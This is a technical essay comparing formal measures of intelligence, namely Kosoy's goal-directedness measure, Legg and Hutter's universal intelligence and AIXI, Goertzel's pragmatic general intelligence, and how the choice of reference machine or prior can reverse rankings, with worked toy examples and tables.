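Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measure under which inventing a goal to fit the behaviour doesn't raise a system's score. As in the hash example, any policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal for some goal, because we can define a goal that rewards only following that policy. We can also make a policy optimal by assuming that every other policy leads to disaster. Her measure therefore lowers a policy's score for longer goals and longer assumptions about the environment.

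Let π be the policy, U a utility function, and ζ the probabilities given in advance to different environments. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find some U and ζ such that

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by the standards of U and ζ. Here ζ₀ is a standard set of probabilities that favours simple environments, and D measures in bits how far ζ departs from it. D is infinite if ζ rules out something that ζ₀ allows, which prevents the trick with disasters.

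Kosoy says that for a fixed goal and fixed assumptions, this measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power applied to policies, with shorter ones given more weight. A policy gets credit only for the bits of optimisation left after subtracting the length of the goal and a penalty for the assumptions.

K ignores computing time, so Kosoy also defined a version that adds the logarithm of the time to the length. Searching through 2ⁿ possibilities then costs about as much as storing n bits. The table shows invented figures for this version, ignoring the assumptions about the environment and counting one bit for each doubling of computing time:

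| System | Cheapest policy that does as well | Utility function | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit that outputs h(x) | 10,030 bits | 10,050 bits | −20 bits |
| Machine that finds inputs whose hashes start with 30 zeros | 10,080 bits | 10,050 bits | 30 bits |
| Traveller who finds a good lunch in any town | 2,000 bits | 500 bits | 1,500 bits |

For the circuit, describing and computing h takes about 10,030 bits. To check whether an output should get a 1, A has to compute h as well, so the utility function takes at least as many bits as the policy and the circuit gets no credit. The circuit might get credit for another goal, but only if that goal were simple and no simpler policy could achieve it equally well. Since the outputs look random, it is hard to think of such a goal.

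The second machine receives a new starting phrase each time and must find a continuation that gives the right kind of hash. Checking an answer takes one hash, but finding one takes about a billion attempts, which accounts for the 30 bits. The machine gets full credit even if it tries continuations blindly. Dividing the score by the resources used, as MIRI does, would lower it.

Several choices remain, including the reference machine. Changing it changes scores in the version based on K by at most a constant. If h is a built-in command on the new machine, the programs for the circuit's policy and its utility function become shorter by about the same amount, so the circuit still scores about zero. But the traveller's score could change by more than 1,500 bits, and two ordinary agents could swap places in the ranking. Kosoy points out that whether a policy's score is infinite doesn't depend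 on the machine. The score is infinite when no program can do as well as the policy, so no program can follow such a policy.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes Kosoy's measure as choosing both the utility function and the machine to make the difference as large as possible. Choosing the machine this way would ruin the measure, because almost anything would get an enormous score on a machine designed to make one utility function very short and every policy very long. Kosoy's later version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), explicitly fixes a universal machine first.

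The assessor also has to decide how much weight to give computing time. If it gets none, the machine that searches for hashes loses its 30 bits. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises a related worry, that some very goal-directed programs may score low because explicit optimisation methods are often simple. A short program that tries every plan and picks the best could be very goal-directed without being much longer than a description of its goal. Counting computing time raises the program's score, but only logarithmically, so a trillion attempts add about 40 bits.

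Kosoy conjectured that if two different goals both explain a highly intelligent policy, then a system that is optimal for one will also do almost perfectly by the other. If so, a sufficiently intelligent system's behaviour would come close to revealing its goal, and nobody would have to choose one. She later wrote that she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though another version might be true. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, she and Alexander Appel define intelligence relative to a given loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. They compare an agent with a baseline mixture of policies, and suggest favouring simple policies in that mixture.

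### Where goals come from

All these measures start with a system that is already separate from its environment. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition and Goertzel's shorter one both assume an agent that already has a clear boundary, abilities and definite goals. They argue that general intelligence begins before problem solving, "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved".

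Weinbaum and Veitas also argue that giving the agent a universal goal that includes all others wouldn't solve the problem, because any action that served one part of the goal would harm another. An agent needs a particular point of view before it can act intelligently. They want to explain how a system acquires one, a process they call *open-ended intelligence*. This process includes the gradual formation of the agent itself and of the distinctions and values it uses to make sense of the world.

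Part of this objection doesn't apply to Goertzel's formal model. Weinbaum and Veitas complain that the usual picture lets the environment change the agent profoundly but not the other way round, and that it excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. In Goertzel's model, the system and environment affect each other, so the environment can include traders who change their prices when the woman changes her habits. Weinbaum and Veitas suggest in a footnote that Goertzel may have meant something like this by "complex environments".

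They are right that the model takes the agent and the goal as given. They think this leads to a chicken-and-egg problem, since an agent with abilities that precede all experience seems to need some primitive intelligence from the start. But a system could have initial abilities without being intelligent, for example if it began with blind trial and error. Goertzel's definition doesn't explain where agents come from, but this doesn't make it circular, any more than a definition of speed is circular for not explaining where cars come from.

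A version of Goertzel's question about what makes the development of a goal intelligent also applies to open-ended intelligence, because whirlpools and crystals form without anyone setting them a goal. If we don't count those processes as intelligent, we need a way to tell them from the ones we do count. We could look at what the resulting agents can achieve, but that brings back a goal-based definition. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly", and it gives no way to compare two systems.

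Their point about boundaries still matters to anyone calculating a score. Suppose the woman keeps the market timetable in a diary and can't remember it otherwise. If the diary is part of the system, she averages about 5.6 points a day in any town where she has had time to fill it in. If it is part of the environment, we have to consider environments without it, where she would eat at the café every day and average 5. Goertzel's equations work with either boundary, so the assessor has to choose one before calculating the score.

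## How does the Legg-Hutter measure try to avoid the circle?

Goertzel's Definition 4.5 needs an assessor to choose a set of patterns, and it lets any function serve as a goal. The measure that Legg and Hutter (2006) propose in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* has neither feature. They start from the informal idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and they formalise "a wide range" as a sum over every environment that a computer program can describe.

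### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation o and a reward r, the agent replies with an action a, and this repeats to produce a history:

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ …

For the woman looking for lunch, the observation might be whether the market opened that day, the reward how good her lunch was, and the action her choice of where to go next. Her policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after each possible history. The environment, written μ, likewise gives the probability of each observation and reward. Since π describes only behaviour, it can stand for a person, a program or somebody rolling dice.

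Each reward is a fraction between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but environments differ in what they reward. Legg and Hutter compare this to training animals. We can't explain to a dog what we want, but we can give it a treat when it does the right thing. *Universal Intelligence* mentions the drawback that an animal tested this way may fail either because it can't do the task or because it never worked out what the task was. Any agent in this framework may fail for the same reasons, and a brilliant agent that didn't care about the reward signal would also get a low score.

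We also need to decide how to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are 90 and 36, but from cycle 641 onwards the explorer is ahead. The usual way to compare them is to multiply the reward in cycle i by γⁱ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. But that gives a different measure of intelligence for each γ, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single one. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and define an agent's value in the environment μ as

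V(π,μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1.

The expected value is an average over all the histories that the agent and environment could produce together, with likelier histories counting for more.

To meet this condition, the rewards for lunch have to shrink over time. If they halve every day, over 99% of the total is available in the first week, before a visitor could learn a weekly timetable. If they shrink by 0.1% a day, half of the total is still to come after about 690 days. The measure includes both cases as separate environments. So we still have to decide how much patience should count, but the answer now depends on how much weight each environment gets.

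### Weighting environments by simplicity

The sum covers every *computable* environment, meaning one where a program can calculate the probabilities of the observations and rewards. Such an environment can still involve chance. No program can predict the flips of a fair coin, but a very short one can assign equal probabilities to heads and tails.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have equal weight. (This is also why Wolpert and Macready's theorem, which gives every function the same weight, doesn't apply here.) Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, to choose the weights. Suppose an IQ test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. An examiner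 who marks 58 as wrong is assuming that an intelligent person would prefer the simpler rule.

In their view, a measure of intelligence should therefore reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses, at least on average. It will do so if simple environments count for more. They measure the complexity of μ by K(μ), the length of its shortest program, and they halve the weight for every extra bit:

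Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π,μ).

Υ, a capital upsilon, is the *universal intelligence* of the policy π, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. On the kind of reference machine they use, no complete program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1. The score is therefore between 0 and 1. It equals the reward an agent could expect if somebody picked an environment at random, with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and put the agent into it without saying which one it was. (With whatever probability is left over, the agent gets nothing.)

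### AIXI, the policy with the highest score

Hutter had already described a policy, which he calls AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. At each step, AIXI multiplies the weight 2^(−K(μ)) of every environment μ by the probability that μ would have produced the history so far. It then uses these new weights to calculate the average future reward of each possible plan across all environments, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

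AIXI can make the best choice and still do badly. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player gets the note only by saying yes. By round 13 an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in that round the man shoots anyone who does. A dim player who hadn't noticed the connection between saying yes and getting the money might say no and survive.

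Suppose the shortest program for the game with the gun is ten bits longer than the one for the ordinary game. Both games fit the first twelve rounds equally well, so AIXI treats the ordinary game as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Saying yes from now on earns the remaining eight notes in the ordinary game and nothing in the game with the gun. Saying no once and then going back to yes earns seven notes in either game. If these were the only two possibilities, always saying yes would earn about 7.99 notes on average and saying no once would earn 7, so AIXI would say yes.

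We use the same weights to calculate scores. By saying no in round 13, the dim player gains seven notes in a game with a tiny weight but loses one note in a game with 1,024 times that weight, so the player's overall score falls. The measure therefore rewards following Occam's razor on average, even though following the razor sometimes leads to disaster.

Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, because both depend on K. Even if we knew K, working through all possible futures would be infeasible. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts running time, but they don't think a definition also has to be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a sequence that followed a rule and still passed them all. They would rather define randomness as the absence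 of any computable regularity, and accept that real tests can check for only some regularities.

Υ comes from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. AIXI's top place under Υ therefore isn't independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence.

### How agents get credit for finding patterns

The formula contains no set C and no term for the amount of pattern in an environment. Agents that find patterns get credit only if they earn more reward as a result. The Conversation's *To create a super intelligent machine start with an equation* likewise argues that anyone who wants to succeed in a complex world has to recognise patterns, so a definition based on success needn't list pattern recognition separately.

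The market opens according to the digits of π, in which gzip would find no pattern. But a fairly short program can simulate the town, so the Legg-Hutter measure gives it a relatively large weight. A visitor who discovers the rule eats better and scores higher, whether or not any examiner has noticed it.

*Universal Intelligence* has a simpler example, in which an agent can go up or down and always sees the same thing. In cycle k it earns 2^(−k) if its last two actions were different, and otherwise nothing. There are no two actions to compare before the third cycle, so an agent that always alternates earns 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.25 in total. An agent that tosses a coin earns 0.125 on average. An agent that keeps statistics on the reward after each single action can't represent the rule. One that keeps statistics on the last two actions can, and it will start to alternate, which raises its score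 without anyone having to check whether it has recognised a pattern.

Legg and Hutter conclude that agents that use more of their history generally get higher scores. Their argument is informal. An agent that uses more history also takes longer to fill its table of statistics, and in this environment the first reward is half of the total available.

An agent can also score well without finding any patterns. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a huge table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent if it did well in enough environments, however inefficient it was.

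The definition isn't circular, because we can explain programs, probabilities and rewards without mentioning intelligence. Goertzel's formal definition wasn't circular either, but it left a long list of choices to the user. Legg and Hutter make nearly all of them in advance. The main exception is the choice of reference machine. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that the measure is biased unless we restrict the allowed machines.

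Legg and Hutter do use the concept of intelligence when they argue for the weights. They favour simple environments because, they say, using Occam's razor is generally considered the intelligent thing to do. As with Goertzel's choice of C, this doesn't make the definition circular, because the formula doesn't refer to intelligent people. A critic who doubts that Occam's razor is central to intelligence has a reason to prefer different weights, but the definition still has a meaning.

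### The hash circuit gets almost nothing

The circuit that outputs a slow hash h(x) whenever it receives x scored very highly under Definition 4.5, because that definition takes the best result over all possible functions. Υ instead adds up weighted results over all environments. The circuit gets a perfect score in an environment that provides x and rewards the output h(x), but a program for this environment has to compute h. If the shortest such program is about 10,050 bits long, as in the earlier example, the environment's weight is 2^(−10,050), or about 1 in 10³⁰²⁵.

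The circuit does badly in simple environments. Suppose the first bit of its output determines whether it goes up or down in the alternating game. Its input there is always the same, so its output is too. It therefore never alternates and earns nothing, which is less than even the coin-tosser earns.

Legg and Hutter make the same argument about Deep Blue. It plays chess superbly, but the rules of chess take a relatively long program to describe, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. They therefore rank it below a crude learning program that only records which actions led to reward. Goertzel also said that chess programs aren't very intelligent, but he reached that result by requiring unpredictable environments rather than breadth.

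### Should simple or complex environments count for more?

A toy case with three environments, whose complexities are 2, 5 and 10 bits, shows how the two approaches differ. Agent P earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others. Agent Q earns half the reward in the simplest environment and the full reward in the other two.

| Agent | Reward where K = 2 | Reward where K = 5 | Reward where K = 10 | Score with weights 2^(−K) | Score with weights K |
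|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.157 | 16 |

With Legg and Hutter's weights, P scores 1/4, and Q scores 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.157. If we multiply each reward by K instead, P scores 2 and Q scores 1 + 5 + 10 = 16. The ranking reverses because Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, whereas Goertzel gives agents credit for coping with complexity.

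The last column is only a rough stand-in for Goertzel's view, since he measures complexity by patterns, not by program length. Adding up the results is also closer to his 2002 essay than to Definition 4.5, which counts only an agent's best function.

Many people would say that Q is the more intelligent of the two, so Legg and Hutter need good reasons for their weights. One reason is mathematical. With infinitely many environments, multiplying by K would give an infinite score to any agent that earned a reasonable amount in enough of them. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given number, so for the weights to have a finite sum, they must eventually shrink as complexity grows. But the simplest environments don't have to get the most weight, because the weights could rise until environments were a thousand bits long and fall only after that. The case for giving the simplest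 ones the most weight rests on Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter also don't need Goertzel's requirement that the functions be complex, which he used to stop a stone from scoring well on a constant function. An environment where every action earns the same reward adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

A simple environment can also be hard to do well in. *Universal Intelligence* calls a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, and distinguishes this from the complexity of the environment. For example, a short program can pick two enormous prime numbers at random, multiply them and reward any agent that recovers them from the product. That environment is simple and so has a relatively large weight, but nobody knows a practical way to do well in it with ordinary computers. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than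 difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works, however hard it is to act on them.

A large family of complex environments can also matter, even if each member has a tiny weight. Suppose the program for a town with a weekly market takes b bits, plus seven bits to list the days on which the market opens. Each town has a weight of about 2^(−(b+7)), but there are 128 possible timetables, so together the towns have a weight of about 2^(−b). A visitor who can learn any timetable does well in all of the towns, and can get far more credit from the family than a visitor who has memorised one timetable and does very well in one town.

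These points make the weights more reasonable than the toy case suggests, but they don't remove the disagreement. If two agents differ as P and Q do, Legg and Hutter's measure ranks the specialist in very simple tasks higher. Legg and Hutter might reply that missing an easy regularity, as Q does, is a serious failing. AIXI wouldn't face the choice, since it does as well as possible on the weighted average, but people and real machines do face it.

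### Legg and Hutter on Goertzel and Smith

*Universal Intelligence* groups Goertzel's formula, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", with definitions that require success in a complex environment rather than across a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter note that Goertzel expected an AI system he was developing to do arbitrarily well by the ranking behind their measure, given enough resources. They infer that he probably saw little conflict between the two definitions.

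That inference is weak because the two standards could rank ordinary systems differently, as they do P and Q, even if a system with unlimited resources did extremely well by both.

The two sides are closer on efficiency. Legg and Hutter reject definitions that require an intelligent system to use few resources. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent. Goertzel had reached a similar view in 2006, when he separated intelligence from "efficient intelligence".

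Legg and Hutter make three criticisms of Smith's definition, in which a checking program marks an agent's answers to a series of problems. First, they say it restricts the problems to those that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so it would ignore a breakthrough that let agents solve harder ones. This seems to misread Smith, because his limit applies to the programs that set and mark the problems, and solving the problems can be much harder.

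Their second criticism is that an agent in Smith's tests only answers questions, whereas success in the real world also requires acting on one's surroundings and dealing with the consequences. The third is that Smith leaves open which tests to use and suggests that researchers contribute them to a common pool. This criticism matters most for circularity, because the researchers who contribute tests take over the assessor's job. Legg and Hutter's measure sums over all computable environments, so nobody has to choose which tests to include.

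### Pragmatic general intelligence

Goertzel came to think that Legg and Hutter's measure was too general for his purposes. In *A Formal Model of Intelligent Agents*, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) remark that highly general models, including Hutter's, have tended to give engineers few specific lessons. People and practical AI systems are partly general and partly specialised for certain surroundings and goals. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) therefore proposed a measure that allows for this, called *pragmatic general intelligence*.

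He separates goals from environments. A goal g is a function that turns a history into rewards, and the agent receives the goal as an extra input. The score is

Π(π) = Σ_{μ,g,T} ν(μ) × γ(g,μ) × τ(g,μ,|T|) × V(π,μ,g,T),

where the sum runs over environments μ, goals g and stretches of time T, whenever it converges. The first factor, ν(μ), is the weight of the environment, and γ(g,μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount on later rewards.) The factor τ is 1 if a stretch of length |T| is a sensible period over which to judge the goal, and 0 if it isn't, so that one doesn't judge a visitor's search for a good market on a single lunch. V is the reward the agent can expect during T.

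If we set ν(μ) to 2^(−K(μ)), give each environment one goal and judge that goal over the whole future, we get Legg and Hutter's score. But we don't have to make these choices. If the three environments in the toy case have equal weights that add up to 1, P scores 0.33 and Q scores 0.83. P comes first only if the simplest environment has more than two-thirds of the total weight.

The *efficient* version also takes account of the resources an agent uses:

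Π_eff(π) = Σ_{μ,g,T,c} ν(μ) × γ(g,μ) × τ(g,μ,|T|) × η(c) × V(π,μ,g,T) / c.

c is an amount of computing resources, with time, memory and energy combined into a single number, and η(c) is the probability that the agent uses that amount while pursuing g in μ over T. An agent that earns 0.8 with 4 units of computing scores 0.2, and one that earns 0.5 with 1 unit scores 0.5.

Dividing by c unduly favours agents that do very little computing. Suppose going to the café every day takes 1 unit of computing and learning the market timetable takes 100. The woman who always goes to the café averages 5 points and scores 5/1 = 5. The woman who learns the timetable averages 5.6 points but scores only 5.6/100 = 0.056. An agent that computes little enough can outscore almost any other, provided that its rewards don't fall as fast as its computing does. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*,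 mentions the alternative of treating low resource use as a separate objective and balancing it against the others. That would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each objective.

He also defines *intellectual breadth*, which measures how evenly an agent's success is spread over different combinations of environment, goal and time. He takes each combination's share of the agent's total weighted success and calculates the entropy of these shares. With equal weights and equal use of resources in the toy case, P has a breadth of 0, because all its success comes from one environment. Q has a breadth of 1.52 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. An agent that did equally badly everywhere would have the maximum breadth, so breadth measures generality, not ability. It also depends on the weights, and Q's breadth falls to about 0.77 bits when they are proportional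 to 2^(−K).

### Do the distributions do the assessor's work?

In Goertzel's early definition, the assessor decided which regularities counted. In the later one, somebody decides how much each environment and goal counts by choosing the distributions ν and γ. If each of two agents does better than the other somewhere, we can rank either one first by giving enough weight to the environments and goals where it does better. Choosing the distributions therefore replaces the assessor's judgement. Goertzel acknowledges this, writing that the formula captures the achievement of complex goals in complex environments, where the assumed distributions gauge complexity.

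But the word "complex" has become very flexible. A set C picks out patterns, so one can check how much pattern an environment contains, whereas ν can be any list of weights, including one that favours towns where every stall sells the same dish. The formula is compatible with giving more weight to complex environments, as Goertzel's slogan suggests, or to simple ones, as Legg and Hutter do. It lets one state this choice precisely but doesn't determine which choice is right. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) takes a similar approach to agents that run on limited hardware. It leaves the utility function to be defined for the task at hand and averages over environments using a given probability distribution.

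We can base ν and γ on the environments and goals that a system actually meets. The 2010 paper also describes how to estimate a real system's scores by observing it in a real environment. But if we take the distributions from the life of a cockroach, cockroaches will probably outscore people. Goertzel made this complaint in *Structure of Intelligence* about defining intelligence as adaptation. *Universal Intelligence* similarly remarks that if success meant having many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. We can avoid ranking cockroaches above people by using human environments and goals, but then the ranking depends largely on whose life we choose.

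Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, suggests a less parochial choice, the *Embodied Communication Prior*, under which something is simple if it is easy to communicate within a community of embodied agents. A market's weekly timetable would be simple by this standard because one person can easily tell another about it, or take her to the market and show her. The digits of π would be harder to convey to somebody who had never heard of circles, even though a short program can produce them.

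This need not bring the circle back, even though communities that communicate are usually intelligent. If we specify the agents by their bodies, their senses and the signals they can exchange, we can measure how long they take to get something across without deciding how intelligent they are. The scores will still depend on which community we pick. For example, dolphins might easily convey the shape of an underwater sound that people might need a diagram to describe.

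Goertzel no longer expects any formula to settle the matter. In 2021 he described intelligence in general as an open-ended phenomenon that no single number or list of numbers can capture. He thinks skill at achieving goals is only one of several measurable features of an intelligent system.

The table compares the main formal definitions. "Polynomial-time tests" are Smith's, and the last two rows are Goertzel's later measures.

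| Definition | Source of goals | Treatment of complexity | What someone must choose | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition 4.5 | Any function, with only the best result counting | More credit for unpredictable environments and for functions that take more computing to optimise | The set C, distances, averages, weighting of environments, way of counting effort | No known way to estimate a score |
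| Polynomial-time tests | The marks given by the checking program | No direct role | Which tests to use and how much each counts | Yes, for a single test over a limited time |
| Universal intelligence | Rewards from the environment | Weight halves with each extra bit | Reference machine | No |
| Pragmatic general intelligence | Goals weighted by γ | Depends on ν and γ | ν, γ and suitable periods of time | Yes, for a computable agent and a finite list of computable cases |
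| Efficient pragmatic general intelligence | Goals weighted by γ | Depends on ν and γ | The same, plus a way to count resources | Yes, under the same conditions, if resource use is also computable |

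## Does the choice of reference machine bring the assessor back?

Legg and Hutter's formula leaves open which reference machine we use to measure program lengths. This choice hardly matters for the complexity of a long string, because changing the machine changes that complexity by at most a fixed constant. It matters much more for universal intelligence, because each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight.

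In the earlier comparison of agents P and Q, the three environments had complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Suppose a second machine swaps the 2-bit program with the 10-bit one and otherwise works exactly like the first. The second machine is still universal, and no complexity changes by more than 8 bits, the cost of a single typed character in the earlier Python examples. But the ranking flips:

| Agent | Score with lengths 2, 5 and 10 | Score with lengths 10, 5 and 2 |
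|---|---|---|
| P | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Q | 0.157 | 0.282 |

Eight bits barely matter to the complexity of a million-bit record, but they change an environment's weight by a factor of 256. Environments with short programs also dominate the sum. As Hibbard points out, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of every agent's score, whichever machine we use. For environments with very short programs, the constant can easily exceed the program's length.

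A similar problem affects Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives more weight to shorter programs. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that if the weights are scaled to add up to 1, changing the machine can multiply a weight by up to 4ᶜ, where c is the constant for the two machines. That is 65,536 if c is 8, and a number with over 600 digits if c is 1,000.

### Choosing a machine to suit one environment

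Hibbard proved in 2008 that a single environment can account for almost the whole score. For any environment μ and any ε > 0, there is a machine on which every agent π satisfies

V(π,μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π,μ)/2 + ε.

The construction starts with an ordinary machine U₀ and a whole number n. The new machine runs μ if its program is the single bit 1. If the program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine ignores them and runs the rest as U₀ would. On any other program it runs forever and produces nothing. The environment μ then has weight 1/2, and all other environments together have weight at most 2⁻ⁿ.

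Let μ be the environment that rewards an agent for outputting the slow hash h(x), and let n be 20. The hash circuit now scores at least 0.5, while an agent that never finds the right hash scores less than a millionth. On the original machine, μ had a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰²⁵. The invariance theorem still holds, but with a constant of about 10,000 bits, because U₀ needs a description of h to imitate the new machine.

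Giving environments equal weights doesn't solve the problem. Hibbard considered environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent's action determines the next state, the observation and the reward. He included every such environment with L to H states, and gave equal weights to those with the same number of states. The lower limit stops a few tiny environments from dominating. The upper limit keeps the number of environments finite, so larger ones can have more weight than smaller ones.

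He then proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for this measure. If the environments never return to an earlier state during the test, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

The condition about states matters. The four environments with only one state each give a fixed reward of 0 or 1 for going up, and a fixed reward of 0 or 1 for going down. An agent that always goes up averages 0.5 across them. An agent that tries going up once, and switches if it earns nothing, averages almost 0.75 over a long test, because it fails only where both actions earn nothing. It can learn because the environment keeps returning to the same state. If every step leads to a new state, the reward for going up there is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever going up earned before.

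Hibbard's proof pairs environments that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. An agent can't tell the two apart before it takes that action in that state, and it never returns to the state to use what it learned. Each possible reward therefore occurs equally often for every agent.

He thought the physical universe also never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments whose past helps predict their future. He proposed writing environments as programs in an ordinary numerical programming language, with lower and upper limits on program length. Short programs that mix arithmetic with "if" statements usually respond similarly to similar actions, so an agent can learn from situations that are similar but not identical.

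This is a sensible proposal, but the measure now depends on the choice of programming language, much as Goertzel's definition depended on the set C. Hibbard acknowledged that numerical operations skew the measure towards environments like the physical world. He thought our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we develop by using our minds in that world.

### How a bad machine can ruin AIXI

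An unsuitable reference machine does limited damage to a system that only predicts. If Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes. The system sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can correct its beliefs. But an agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, and it may never take the action that would show its beliefs are wrong.

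Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how serious this can be. They average all environments into one, called a *universal mixture* and written ξ, using weights that depend on the machine. An agent's intelligence, Υ_ξ(π), is its expected reward in ξ. Their setup differs slightly from the 2007 measure because they discount future rewards and include environments that might stop producing observations. The proofs rely on being able to add a lot of weight to any computable environment and still have a universal mixture, provided that every other environment keeps some weight.

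Leike and Hutter's first theorem shows that, for agents that care only about the next m steps, there is a universal mixture for which every policy is optimal. Suppose the woman looking for lunch cares only about the next 10,000 days, and each day chooses between the market and the café. The reference machine reads the first 10,000 bits of every program as a list of swaps. If the bit for a day is 1, the town responds as though she had made the other choice. Every list of swaps has the same weight, so on average her choices make no difference. Hibbard had said it would be interesting to construct a machine on which all agents have almost the same intelligence. This is one way to do it, if we count every program for each environment and not only the shortest. But every program on this machine is longer than 10,000 bits, and Leike and Hutter call this choice of machine unnatural.

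The second theorem is more troubling. For any computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ in which π's action is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and can expect a reward above ε in ξ by continuing to do so.

The proof uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until the agent departs from π, and then gives no reward ever again. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The new mixture is

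ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Let π be the policy of eating at the café every day, and let ε be 0.1. If 9 points count as a reward of 1, the café is worth about 0.56. The agent starts with a 10/11 probability that a single visit to the market will ruin every future lunch. Years of eating at the café don't change this belief, because ν and ξ make the same predictions for anyone who never goes to the market. Going to the market is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agent stays at the café for good.

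This *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI do worse than chance. In Leike and Hutter's example, a policy correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence and gets the others wrong. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy is right a third of the time, whereas a coin-tosser is right half the time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a prior that prevents a time-limited version of AIXI from taking any action.

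Three results about intelligence scores follow. Each holds for every ε > 0, and "AIXI on ξ" means the agent that is optimal in the mixture ξ:

| What is fixed | What we can choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture ξ that determines the score | A mixture ξ′ for AIXI | Υ_ξ(AIXI on ξ′) is less than ε above the lowest possible score |
| AIXI on ξ | A mixture ξ′ for the score | Υ_ξ′(AIXI on ξ) ≤ ε, although the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε |
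| Any computable policy π | A mixture ξ′ for the score | Υ_ξ′(π) is less than ε below the highest possible score |

The proof of the first result starts with a computable policy that does almost as badly as possible, and makes AIXI dogmatic about it. Such a policy exists because a lookup table can copy the worst possible agent for long enough that later rewards hardly count. The second result requires only giving a weight of 1 − ε to an environment that sends the agent to hell if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and otherwise gives it the full reward forever. The third result uses the dogmatic prior again, and implies that on some machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

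One response is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts on it for a while. The woman with the dogmatic prior would then sometimes act as though the market were safe, and discover that it is. But exploration can be dangerous, since some environments contain traps. Leike and Hutter note that one agent guaranteed to eventually do well must take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration also improves the agent without settling which machine should determine its score.

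### Does any ranking survive every machine?

Leike and Hutter prove that if we include all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. So with all of them included, we can't avoid weights by making this the standard for calling one agent more intelligent than another. Smith used a similar standard for his tests.

Suppose two agents have had the same experiences and now make different choices, and one does better afterwards in some environment. We can describe another environment that produces the same experiences, then gives full reward forever for the other agent's choice and nothing for any alternative. Each agent therefore does better than the other in at least one environment.

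This also means that if two deterministic agents ever respond differently to the same experiences while rewards still matter, we can rank either one first by choosing a machine that gives enough weight to the right environment. That undermines a defence that works well elsewhere. *Realism about the external world* (2026), a debate about a theory that uses similar probabilities, argues that the theory's predictions are only those that hold for every universal machine. If we applied this rule to universal intelligence, we couldn't rank any such pair of agents.

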